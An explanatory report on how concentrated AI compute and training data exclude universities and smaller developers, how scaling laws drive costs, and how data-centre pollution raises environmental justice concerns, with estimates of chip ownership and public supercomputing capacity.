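# Unequal access and environmental justice in the scaling of AI training data and compute

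## Background: training data, computing power and environmental justice

Building advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, takes very large datasets and very large amounts of computing power, and a few companies hold most of both. Academic researchers and smaller firms say this concentration shuts them out of building the leading models and makes it hard for them to check other developers' models. Civil rights and environmental groups say the data centres where companies build and run the models bring pollution, water use and higher bills to neighbourhoods that benefit little. Some critics connect the two complaints, arguing that the same concentration hides the environmental harm.

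### How developers make a large model

A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Training sets these weights by running a huge number of examples through the model while an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce errors in the output.

Developers and the data workers they hire build training datasets by collecting text, images and other material from across the internet, removing duplicates and some of the harmful content, and putting the rest into a standard format. This can take a lot of labour. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, training datasets have grown from billions to trillions of data points.

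Developers then run the collection through the model in a stage called pre-training, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computation) or comparable chips. The chips sit in data centres, large buildings full of computers with heavy-duty power and cooling. Some developers own their data centres and others rent. During post-training, the next stage, people rate the model's answers or supply specialist examples, and developers adjust the weights again. Post-training needs a moderate amount of computing and a lot of human labour, though developers have begun to replace some of the labour with synthetic data, which algorithms or simulations generate.

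Inference means running the finished model for users. Each answer takes little computing power, but the total grows for as long as people use the model. "Reasoning" systems, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, use more computing power per question than their predecessors did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes much of the recent improvement in AI to post-training and extra computing at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models. Counting only the energy used in the training run therefore leaves out a growing part of the total. It also leaves out experiments, even though research and development accounts for most of AI companies' spending on computing power.

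Compute is the computing power used to build or run a model. People measure it in chips, arithmetic operations or electricity, and these measures can diverge because newer chips do more operations with the same electricity. Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat, which the data centre has to remove, often by evaporating water. Power plants that burn gas or coal emit carbon dioxide, nitrogen oxides (NOx) and fine particles (PM2.5). NOx and PM2.5 are the two air pollutants that matter most for estimates of harm to health. A large data centre can use as much electricity as a small city, according to Axios' *AI boom fuels "environmental justice" fears in communities of color*.

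Developers keep scaling up mostly because it has worked. Models with more parameters, data and compute tend to do better across a wide range of tasks, and the improvement has been regular enough for researchers to describe it with "scaling laws". A company that can forecast how much a bigger training run will improve its model has a reason to pay for one, and to worry that a rival will do so first. The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and the biggest runs have probably passed 10^26 operations. Algorithms have also become more efficient, by one estimate two to six times a year, so developers could have matched an older model with a fraction of its compute. Instead, they used the efficiency gains to build larger and better models, and total compute still rose.

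By early 2026, according to the same report, a training run at the leading edge cost about $500 million in computing alone, and projections for the next generation ranged from $1 billion to $10 billion. At those prices, there are few frontier developers, meaning companies that train models at or near the largest scale of the day.

### The compute divide, and two kinds of openness

The compute divide is the gap in computing power between large companies and everyone else, especially universities. No university department can spend $500 million on a single experiment.

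Developers without large-scale computing power can still do some AI work. In distillation, they train a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Other teams have learned to spread one training job over several sites. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these methods have together made many projects less dependent on huge centralised facilities. But distillation cannot push past the best existing model, and it leaves the student's developer reliant on whoever could afford to build the teacher.

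Outsiders' options also depend on how much of a model its developer releases. Users of a closed model send questions to the company's servers and get answers back. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, whether or not its data and code are public. A fully open model comes with its parameters, training data and training code.

The difference between open weights and full openness matters when someone asks why a model behaves as it does. Suppose a model gives worse medical advice in Hausa than in English. A researcher with the weights can measure the gap and try to narrow it with further training. The researcher needs the original training data to find out whether it contained too little Hausa or poor-quality Hausa. Testing that explanation by retraining the model from scratch also requires the code and a great deal of compute, so even full openness does not close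 the compute divide.

The public and policymakers know little about the data, development process or safety testing behind most advanced AI models. Some developers disclose a great deal, including the Swiss makers of the language model Apertus. Companies have a fair reason to withhold some of this information, since disclosure can give away trade secrets, but this leaves independent researchers with less to study.

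### Externalities and environmental justice

An externality is harm that an activity causes to people who neither chose it nor are compensated for it. Fumes from a gas-fired power station that supplies a data centre are an example, because they can contribute to asthma in people living downwind, and the price of an AI subscription need not cover that harm.

Economists usually want to know how large such a cost is and how to include it in the price. Environmental justice is also concerned with who bears it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, says in *A primer on environmental justice* that the term has no universal definition or agreed metric, but it identifies three recurring parts. Distributive justice concerns who bears the pollution and who gets clean air. Procedural justice concerns who has a say, including, for example, whether residents hear about a plant before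 officials approve it, and in a language they read. Recognition concerns whether decision-makers consider a community's own circumstances, such as existing illness and pollution, or treat everyone as the average resident.

*Reconceiving Environmental Justice* (Schlosberg, 2004) is still the usual starting point for dividing environmental justice into distribution, recognition and participation. In it, the political theorist David Schlosberg criticizes theorists in the line of John Rawls for reducing justice to the fair division of goods when activists were asking for more. Drawing on the philosophers Iris Marion Young and Nancy Fraser, he argues that disrespect is one cause of unequal shares, because people whom others disregard drop out of politics, and decisions then go against them. The theorist David Miller objects that recognition is not a separate part of justice, since any fair distribution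 already presupposes equal respect. Schlosberg replies that this may be true in theory, but in actual politics the respect is often missing, and without it the fair distribution never arrives. If he is right, an even spread of pollution over rich and poor would not settle whether officials had treated a community fairly.

Countries also differ in what they measure. American research has centred on race. European research leans more on economic deprivation, perhaps partly because some countries, including France, prohibit collecting data on racial and ethnic origin. A finding about race and data centres in Virginia may therefore have no French equivalent. In Latin America the emphasis is on rights to information, participation and legal redress, which the Escazú Agreement of 2018 guarantees.

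### Warren County and the federal orders

Activists and historians trace the environmental justice movement to a fight over a landfill in Warren County, North Carolina. In the summer of 1978, someone illegally dumped PCBs (polychlorinated biphenyls, industrial chemicals that cause cancer) along 240 miles of the state's roads. That December, Governor James B. Hunt Jr. announced that the state would bury the 60,000 tons of contaminated soil at Afton, a rural community in the county. Residents fought the plan in court and lost. In 1982, a broader coalition tried to stop the trucks in person (UNC Libraries, 2022). The protests lasted seven weeks and led to more than 500 arrests, but the state still delivered more than 7,000 truckloads of soil to the community, which was 60% Black.

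The residents were protesting the government's lawful choice of where to put the waste. They had grounds to object because, according to the Exchange Project's *Warren County*, the site did not meet the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) guidelines for hazardous waste landfills. The OECD describes these as protests against illegal dumping, which is slightly misleading, since the dumping was a crime that nobody defended. It took the residents more than twenty years to get the state to keep its promise to clean up the site.

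In 1987 the Commission for Racial Justice, part of the United Church of Christ, published a study which found that most toxic waste sites were in places where many residents belonged to minorities, according to Scientific American.

President Bill Clinton made environmental justice federal policy on 11 February 1994 with Executive Order 12898, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Actions To Address Environmental Justice in Minority Populations and Low-Income Populations* (1994). He told each agency to identify and address "disproportionately high and adverse human health or environmental effects" of its work on minority and low-income populations. Agencies also had to widen public participation and collect data on the race and income of people living around certain polluting sites. One clause applies the idea of recognition to families who live on the fish they catch. A safety limit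 that assumes the average diet can be far too loose for them, so the order has agencies gather data on what they eat and warn them of the risks.

The order's last section states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. This weakened the order, because residents could ask an agency to follow it but could not sue if the agency did nothing.

President Joe Biden widened the policy with orders in 2021 and 2023. President Donald Trump revoked both on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, and told agencies to close their environmental justice offices as far as the law allowed. The next day he revoked Clinton's order through the Federal Register's *Ending Illegal Discrimination and Restoring Merit-Based Opportunity* (2025), which targeted what he called illegal preferences based on race and sex. Federal agencies then took down the plans Biden had required on environmental justice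 or issued new policies rejecting its principles, according to Harvard Law School's *Agencies Removed Environmental Justice Strategic Plans* (2025).

The revocation had a limited effect on the law. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump Administration Environmental-Justice-Related Executive Orders* (2025) points out that a president cannot amend a statute by executive order, and that the EPA must still consider at-risk groups when it reviews national air quality standards under the Clean Air Act. The civil rights organisation NAACP relies on the same act in its challenge to the gas turbines at xAI's data centre in Memphis. Changes to funding and civil rights rules went further. The EPA cancelled a $2.8 billion programme of environmental justice grants. In June 2026, *Trump's EPA Unlawfully Cancelled Environmental Justice Grants, Judge Rules* (Dalban, 2026) reported that a judge had found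 the cancellation unlawful but had not ordered the agency to restart the programme. A court order of 22 July did require a restart, but a divided appeals court halted that order in August, according to *Appeals court sides with EPA on climate grant pause* (Clark, 2026).

The same month, the EPA sent the White House a draft rule that would remove parts of its nondiscrimination regulations (Bogardus, 2026, *EPA to trim environmental justice rules*). The draft targets "disparate impact", the principle that a neutral rule can count as discriminatory if it burdens one race or sex more than others. Most complaints about the siting of data centres allege disparate impact, and hardly any allege that a company chose a site because Black or Latino people lived there.

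### Four claims

Critics of AI's growth tend to run together four claims that need separate evidence.

1. Concentration of data and compute shuts other people out of building advanced AI.
2. It weakens outside scrutiny, because those who might check the models lack the means.
3. The environmental costs fall on people who gain least from AI.
4. Concentration hides those costs.

A person can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. A researcher who cannot train a large model might still examine an open-weight one very well, so the exclusion would be real but the damage to scrutiny small. Pollution might fall on poor neighbourhoods even when the public is fully aware of it.

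Civil rights groups focus most on who bears the burdens of data centres. They liken the facilities to the highways and refineries of earlier decades, which went where land was cheap and opposition weak, and the NAACP calls the build-out one of the country's "fastest-expanding environmental justice threats". Developers dispute parts of this. Beale Infrastructure, the company behind a proposed data centre near Tucson, Arizona, told Axios that its latest design would use no more drinking water than a typical office. The claim that the people who bear these burdens also gain the least gets much less attention. Testing it requires measuring jobs, tax revenue and everyday use of AI, which are harder to attribute to a particular neighbourhood than exhaust is.

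No single kind of measurement covers all four claims. Counts of chips and spending show who owns the computing power, which is evidence about exclusion but not about pollution, since a university could be short of GPUs even if the air around every data centre were clean. Publication records and surveys of researchers show more directly how the shortage affects people's work, and they also provide some evidence about scrutiny. Audits of training data are relevant to both exclusion and scrutiny, since they show who could collect the data and how much of it outsiders can inspect.

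Energy measurements show how much energy computing uses, but they don't show who lives near the power stations. Health models start from marginal emissions, the extra pollution from one more unit of electricity demand, and estimate the resulting illness without counting actual cases. Maps compare census tracts (US statistical areas of a few thousand people) near data centres with those further away. However, living near a site is only a rough proxy for breathing its exhaust, and the power station may be in another county. Court files and local disputes provide permits, readings and testimony for specific places, but only where somebody contested a site.

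The claim that concentration hides the harms is the hardest to test. Gaps in disclosure are easy to find. A company can report its carbon emissions based on the grid that supplied its power (location-based emissions) or after crediting its purchases of clean energy (market-based emissions), and a large buyer of clean energy will report much lower emissions by the second method. But a small company can do the same, or publish nothing. To blame concentration itself, a critic would have to show that disclosure gets worse as companies get bigger, or that outsiders with more compute and data would have exposed what the large companies did not disclose.

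## The argument that scale both excludes and pollutes

Two papers from 2020 and 2021 still shape the debate about AI and inequality. One is about who gets to do AI research, and the other is about who is harmed by large language models. Neither fully explains why scale causes both problems, but published scaling laws provide most of the missing explanation.

### Who gets to do the research

Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, begin with a change in the hardware AI researchers used. Until 2012, researchers mostly used the same general-purpose computers and competed on ideas. That year, a program trained on GPUs won ImageNet, an annual image-recognition contest, with results that surprised the field. After that, whoever had more specialised hardware had an advantage.

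Ahmed and Wahed predict the consequences using a simple model from the economics of science, in which an institution's output of papers depends on its knowledge, skills, materials, equipment and effort. If equipment becomes more expensive, institutions that cannot afford it should fall behind. Cheaper equipment has the opposite effect. Bitnet, a forerunner of the internet, helped mid-tier universities by making collaboration cheaper. AI research was already expensive. Training AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, cost DeepMind an estimated $35 million, while the world's largest robotics lab, at Carnegie Mellon University, had an annual budget of $90 million.

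Ahmed and Wahed tested the prediction on 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. They used 47 conferences in other parts of computer science, and the patterns these shared with AI conferences before 2012, to estimate what AI conferences would have looked like without that year's breakthrough. Compared with this estimate, 46 large technology companies had about 44 more papers per AI conference per year, and the 50 top-ranked universities had about 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 had about 14 fewer. The companies' increase came mainly from papers written with universities, with about 41 more of these and only 8 more written alone. As a check, Ahmed and Wahed repeated the analysis as if the breakthrough had happened in software engineering, or in 2009, and found no effect, which supports their result.

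The study is better evidence that AI research shifted towards large companies than that compute was the reason. Deep learning also made data and specialist staff more valuable, and Ahmed and Wahed count both among the large companies' advantages. Their evidence for compute in particular is indirect. It comes from an analysis of the wording of papers, which suggests that large companies focus more on deep learning than universities do. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 500 AI researchers and found that they worried more about talent and data than about compute, except for those who already used a lot of compute.

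Some of the exclusion also predates deep learning. Historically Black colleges and universities in the United States published 260 papers at the leading AI conferences over twenty years, compared with 3,302 from Microsoft alone. The 2012 deep learning breakthrough had no discernible effect on how many papers they published.

### Who pays for the models

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues ask whether language models can be too big. A "stochastic parrot" is their name for a program that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Much of the paper is about bias and misuse, but its first argument is about the expense and environmental harm of training large models.

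"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that scale "doubly punishes marginalized communities", who gain least from large models and suffer most from the environmental damage. Its examples are the residents of the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, and the 800,000 people affected by floods in Sudan. Developers were building ever larger models for English but nothing comparable for Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, or for Sudanese Arabic. High training costs also limit who can contribute and which languages get good tools. The paper cites an estimate that a gain of 0.1 on BLEU, a standard score for machine translation, cost $150,000 in extra computing.

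Bender and colleagues rely on other people's evidence and do not try to measure how much any model adds to flooding in Sudan, which must be a minute share. They object to the pattern of who gains and who loses. A developer could change who gains by building an excellent model for Dhivehi, but that would not change who loses. Their complaint also differs from that of people who live near data centres, because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it is emitted, whereas soot and nitrogen oxides mostly harm people downwind. Marciniak (2026) makes the local version of the argument in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, which is that the benefits of AI may spread across the world while residents with little influence over the decisions bear the burdens.

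Gebru was co-leading Google's ethics team when she and her co-authors submitted the paper to a conference in October 2020. According to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*, Google fired her nine days before the conference accepted it, after she refused to take her name off. Google said she had resigned. The paper came out the following March with her name on it. This is one disputed case, and it concerns scrutiny of AI companies more than exclusion, since Gebru had access to compute but worked for a company whose products she was criticising.

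### The common cause, step by step

Bender and colleagues describe both ends of the argument, the barriers to entry and the environmental harm. With the middle filled in, it runs like this:

1. Models improve as developers add compute, but each further improvement takes a larger multiple of it.
2. Each improvement therefore costs more money and more electricity, unless chips and algorithms improve fast enough to compensate.
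3. As the price rises, fewer organisations can pay it.
4. Those that can pay earn the revenue that funds the next round, so the group stays small.
5. The resulting pollution falls on people who neither build the models nor gain much from them.
6. This is unjust, and researchers should stop treating scale as the main route to progress.

The claim about shrinking gains has the best evidence. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and measured their loss, or how badly a model predicts the next piece of unseen text. When they divided compute sensibly between model size and data, loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.05.

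To cut the loss by 5 per cent, a developer has to increase compute by a factor k for which k^−0.05 = 0.95, so k = 0.95^−20, or about 2.8. A second cut of 5 per cent brings the total to 7.8 times the original compute. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute, as the philosopher Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025).

A leading training run cost $500 million in early 2026. One such step would raise that to $1.4 billion, and two would raise it to $3.9 billion. These estimates are unrealistic because they leave out price changes and better algorithms, but they show how steeply costs rise.

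### How well the exponent holds up

Later studies mostly agree with Kaplan and colleagues. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published exponents and finds that nearly all studies that fit the same simple curve get about 0.05, including those behind GPT-3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's models. The main outlier is GPT-4, for which a curve fitted to points read off OpenAI's published chart gives 0.067. That exponent would lower the 2.8 to about 2.2.

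The simple curve does have a flaw, because it implies that loss can fall to zero. People's next words are partly unpredictable, so there must be a floor. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a curve with a floor of 1.69:

loss = 1.69 + K × compute^−0.154

Here K is a constant, the floor on the loss. The exponent of 0.154 applies only to the part of the loss above K, so although it is about three times as large as 0.05, the two are not directly comparable. Starting from a loss of 2.5, a 5 per cent cut in the total takes about 3 times the compute, much as before. Starting from 2.0, it takes more than 12 times. On this version of the law, each step therefore takes more compute as models improve, which strengthens the critics' case.

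The exact multiple is uncertain, however. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) shows that leaving out the floor can change a fitted exponent nearly twofold for the Pythia family of open models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reports that the curves of Kaplan and Hoffmann also diverge strongly above about 10^22 operations. The largest runs have probably passed 10^26. A multiple of 2.8 is a reasonable illustration, but it is not reliable enough for budgeting.

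Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the advice on how to use compute. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any increase into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers had been training their models on too little text, and that data should double whenever model size doubles. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same amount of compute by training on four times as much data. Smaller models are cheaper to run, which helps anyone short of chips. But the finding also made a huge text collection as necessary as the hardware, so the exclusion argument now covers data as well.

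Loss matters more to engineers than to customers, and smaller reductions in loss may not mean smaller gains in usefulness. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 70-fold increase in compute cuts loss by only about 19 per cent, yet people noticed a large improvement each time.

In *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, Lu (2026) calculates the energy used as compute divided by efficiency. To cut loss by 5 per cent without using more electricity, a developer needs 2.8 times the efficiency, or about one and a half doublings. Lu cites an estimate that algorithms for one image-recognition task doubled in efficiency every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. At that pace, the necessary gain takes about two years, and a developer who wants the lower loss sooner has to use more electricity.

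### The loop from compute to revenue and back

High prices alone would not keep the group of leading developers small, since a newcomer could raise the money. Marciniak describes a cycle that favours companies already in the lead. Access to compute produces better models, which attract customers, whose payments finance the next round of infrastructure. Hiring strengthens their lead in a similar way. Large companies hired 180 faculty members away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, according to a count that Ahmed and Wahed cite, and each departure left a university less able to compete.

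This loop is in tension with the claim that gains shrink. If each step costs 2.8 times as much as the last, revenue eventually has to grow at a similar rate, or the loop stalls. Ord argues in the Forethought essay that financial returns may grow much faster than technical scores, because a system that could replace a large share of human labour would be worth almost any training bill. If returns grow more than in proportion to spending, every company should invest as much as it can, and only a handful can invest enough to matter. If they don't, the current concentration depends on investors' willingness to keep paying. The scaling laws cannot settle which case holds, because they don't include prices or customers. Even a profitable loop would eventually run into limits on power, chip manufacturing or training data.

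### What defenders of scale can say

A $500 million training run that serves 100 million users costs $5 per user, and it can replace thousands of smaller runs that companies and universities would otherwise have done separately. On this view, concentration saves energy, since ten rivals training similar models use about ten times as much electricity as one. Spending more on training can also save money later. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), some developers deliberately train small models on far more text than Hoffmann and colleagues' ratio recommends, because small models are cheap to run.

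That reply is strong for training but weaker for use. Bender and colleagues warned that running a model might cost far more in the long run than training it. Reasoning systems have since increased the compute needed for each answer. OpenAI's chart for o1 shows that each equal gain in accuracy on competition mathematics takes several times more compute than the last. Adding users does not spread this compute, because every question requires it again. Sharing a model also does not change where the harm occurs, so someone who lives beside the power station breathes the same exhaust however many people use the model.

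Large operators can also run cleaner hardware. *The Hidden Costs of AI* (Winsta, 2025), a short review of other people's measurements, reports that efficient chips and a well-chosen site can cut a model's emissions by a factor of 10 to 100. Idle servers draw 30 to 70 per cent of their peak power, so a university cluster that sits half empty between deadlines wastes electricity. Moving the same work from a few big data centres to hundreds of departmental machine rooms would probably raise emissions. But part of the saving comes from the site, and companies also choose sites for land, price and a quick grid connection. Winsta notes that many data centres are in places such as Virginia, where the grid relies heavily on fossil fuels.

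The cost of any given ability also falls quickly. Ord's essay puts the yearly gains from better algorithms at about threefold, and Lu cites a fall of more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024 in the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the original ChatGPT model. A group that cannot afford this year's best model may be able to afford its equal in a year or two, so much of the exclusion is temporary. But better algorithms do not make the curve less steep. *Logarithmic-time Schedules* compares training methods and finds that improved ones saved a roughly constant share of compute at every size and left the exponent almost unchanged. Each further 5 per cent improvement still takes about 2.8 times as much compute as the last, though from a lower starting point.

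Open-weight models are probably the best answer to the argument that scale excludes people. One company pays for the training, and thousands of teams can then adapt the model without repeating that training, which also saves electricity. Winsta objects that many researchers still lack the computing power to work with these models. The arrangement also lasts only as long as some well-funded developer is willing to give its models away.

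### Efficiency and the rebound effect

Most of these replies depend on efficiency, and critics answer that efficiency can raise total use. The economist William Stanley Jevons made this argument about coal in 1865, when he wrote that better steam engines had increased Britain's consumption by making steam power worth using in more places. Economists call this the rebound effect. Marciniak applies it to AI, arguing that efficient chips and models use fewer resources per task, but lower costs lead to more tasks and more complex ones.

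Total electricity is the electricity per task multiplied by the number of tasks. If the electricity per task halves, the total falls only if people run fewer than twice as many tasks. After a 280-fold improvement, use would have to grow 280-fold to bring the total back to where it started.

Something similar has happened in training, where developers have used their savings from better algorithms to build larger models. A threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency is almost exactly enough to cut loss by 5 per cent on an unchanged budget, but developers raised their budgets as well.

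Rising totals do not prove that efficiency caused the rise, however. Demand could have grown anyway, because the models became more useful or because investors were eager to pay. Proving a rebound would require an estimate of how much people would have used AI at the old prices. Winsta asserts that growing use frequently offsets the gains but offers no such estimate. Marciniak is more careful and treats rebound as one of several influences on emissions, along with the carbon intensity of the extra electricity and the time and place of the computing. Extra use plausibly consumes some of the savings, but the critics' argument requires it to consume all of them, which has much less support.

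### Facts and values in the argument

The first five steps of the argument are open to measurement. Even whether revenue keeps pace with costs will show up in company accounts.

No measurement can show that it is wrong for only a few organisations to build the largest models. Physicists share a handful of very expensive particle accelerators, and few people call their field undemocratic, partly because governments pay for the machines and outside teams can apply to use them. This suggests that the objection is mostly to private control rather than size. Marciniak takes a similar view. He says concentration is not in itself a violation of human rights and nobody is entitled to unlimited compute, but universities should keep enough capacity to test companies' claims independently.

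The question about the Maldives is also a moral one. Someone who adds up gains and losses could accept a tiny harm to islanders in exchange for large benefits to hundreds of millions of users. Most advocates of environmental justice reject that reasoning, especially when the people harmed had no say. With better carbon accounting, both sides would know how large the harm is, but they would still disagree about whether it is acceptable.

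The remedies for the two complaints can also conflict. Ahmed and Wahed suggest that governments may need to provide a national research cloud, meaning publicly funded computing for academics. Bender and colleagues repeat a similar call and also ask researchers to use less energy. If public computing lets more people train models, it will probably use more electricity, which would add to pollution at least until the grid is clean. People who care about both access and pollution have to decide how much more pollution they would accept for wider access.

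## Counts of hardware and spending: who owns the computing power

No company has to publish how many AI chips it owns, and cloud providers treat the numbers as highly confidential. Researchers estimate them from suppliers' revenue, spending reports, press releases and the lists of options that cloud companies show their customers. The estimates all put a few companies, mostly American, far ahead of everyone else, but they differ a good deal on the size of the lead.

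### Owners and users of the chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia and its competitors have delivered, mostly from the revenue they report, and then divides the chips among buyers. Nvidia has said several times since 2024 that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch splits that half using analysts' estimates, which it checks against each buyer's capital spending. It also assigns to Google and Amazon all the chips they design themselves. This helps explain how five companies can account for a little over half of Nvidia's data-centre sales and still own 71 per cent of the total.

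Because chips differ in speed, Epoch converts them into "H100-equivalents" by dividing each chip's peak rate of low-precision arithmetic by that of the H100, Nvidia's flagship chip, launched in 2023. One of Google's newer TPUs counts as about 2.3 H100s. Peak rates are only a rough guide to how fast a chip trains a real model. Suppliers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were already running.

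Epoch AI's method covers large owners in much more detail than small ones. It groups smaller cloud companies, ordinary businesses and national laboratories under "Other" and has no full breakdown of that category. The data also omit the chips' locations. Epoch credits rented chips to the company that owns them, not the AI developer renting them, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little hardware, barely appear among the owners.

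Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five frontier developers used in December 2025, regardless of who owned it. The estimate for OpenAI is among the more certain because the company has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres. Google and Meta do not disclose how they divide their chips between frontier AI and other uses, so the estimates for their laboratories have wide ranges.

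| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents, median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 per cent of the total if 16 million were running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in May with a rougher method. The rest of the world's AI chips are used to select advertisements and posts for social media feeds, serve cloud customers, or run models for smaller developers and for fields such as biology and robotics.

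Ownership is more concentrated than frontier development, but outsiders can in principle still get computing power, because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle rent chips to anyone who can pay. A university that rents, however, is bidding against the frontier developers. By May 2026 the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30 per cent since the start of the year, and Epoch AI thinks the most likely reason is buying by OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, xAI's first site in Memphis, and part of a second data centre.

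The unused room may also disappear. Epoch offers a naive illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with a fifth of the world's AI compute and expand theirs a third faster each year than everyone else does. Their share would reach two fifths in about two and a half years and four fifths within five, if both companies could keep paying for the expansion.

### Capital spending and the price of a training run

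Company accounts are audited, so spending figures are firmer evidence than chip counts, though harder to interpret. In 2025 Microsoft's capital spending was about $110 billion, Google's about $90 billion and Meta's $72 billion, according to Epoch AI. Oracle spent about $35 billion in the year to November. None of these companies reports how much of this went to AI. Amazon spent the most, but a large minority of that paid for warehouses and other retail infrastructure.

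Spending has kept rising. In its May essay, Epoch AI expected worldwide capital spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. In the United States, investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4 per cent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from an earlier 0.7 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

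The cost of a single training run has risen even faster than the budgets. Google spent less than $1,000 in 2017 on computing for its first transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots, and almost $200 million in 2023 on computing for Gemini Ultra, according to *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024). The compute in the largest runs grows four- or fivefold a year, while the compute that the same money buys grows roughly 30 per cent a year, so the cost of these runs grows about 3.5 times a year (4.5 divided by 1.3). At that rate, the $500 million run of early 2026 would cost about $1.7 billion by early 2027. Companies could slow this growth by using more of their compute for post-training and for answering users, as they have begun to do.

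### Public machines against private ones

In January 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was the US government's Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which had 27,648 Nvidia chips. By March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 newer chips. Its hardware was worth about $7 billion, and it needed as much power as 250,000 households.

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues searched company announcements, the Top500 ranking of supercomputers and other public records for large clusters of AI chips. They included any system with at least 1 per cent of the performance of the leading machine of its day, and found about 500 from 2019 to early 2025. Companies owned 40 per cent of their combined computing power in 2019 and 80 per cent in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20 per cent.

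In 2025, private companies held at least four units of computing capacity for every public one. In 2019, they held about two for every three held by everyone else. According to Epoch AI's dataset, private capacity has grown by a factor of 2.7 a year and public capacity by a factor of 1.8, so the ratio of private to public capacity grows by half each year. If both rates held, it would have reached about eight to one by late 2026.

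The true ratio is probably worse for the public sector, because governments tend to announce their supercomputers, whereas Google says little about where it installs its TPUs. Pilz and colleagues estimate that they found only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, though they think the overall distribution is broadly representative. Public capacity also overstates what is available for academic AI research, because government machines do military work and ordinary scientific simulation too, and most were not designed for AI training.

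Universities buy far fewer GPUs than large technology companies do. Harvard announced in 2023 that it had bought 384 H100s. In 2024, Princeton said it would buy 300, in the same week that Meta announced it would buy 350,000. Klyman and colleagues reported that academics with any access to GPUs typically had one to eight.

Governments have tried to fill the gap with shared machines. The United States began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in January 2024, combining time on federal supercomputers with credits and services donated by companies. Britain opened Isambard-AI in Bristol in July 2025, with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each roughly as powerful as an H100. It cost £225 million, less than Meta's average capital spending over two days that year. Germany inaugurated JUPITER, Europe's largest public machine, that September with about 24,000 of the same chips. By October the European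 Union had chosen 19 "AI factories", which offer start-ups and researchers computing time and technical help. JUPITER and Isambard-AI together come to about 29,000 H100-equivalents, and OpenAI was using about 59 times that much by the end of 2025.

Even so, these machines are large enough for serious work. At its theoretical peak, JUPITER could do 10^26 operations, roughly the scale of the largest training runs, in about seven weeks. No real run gets near the peak, and no single project gets the whole machine for months, because public supercomputers are meant to serve many users. A government that wanted its researchers to train one very large model could probably arrange it, but would have to turn away most of the other applicants.

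By late 2025, India's government was subsidising time on more than 38,000 GPUs, most of which belong to private cloud companies. Nvidia attributes about 15 per cent of its 2025 AI sales to "sovereign AI", its name for projects that governments outside the United States support, and Epoch AI finds that companies also appear to own most of these projects. Subsidies like India's give researchers cheaper computing time, but they leave the state without hardware of its own and last only as long as they are funded.

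### Which countries have the chips

For *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins went through the websites of six cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, in October 2023. They listed every "cloud region", a cluster of linked data centres that customers can choose to use, and recorded which Nvidia chips each region offered.

The study found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries, so most countries had none. Thirty countries had at least one region with GPUs. China had 27 regions with GPUs and the United States had 22, together almost as many as the rest of the world. The American regions had better chips. Of the nine regions that offered the H100, eight were in the United States and one was in the Netherlands. US export controls kept the H100 out of China.

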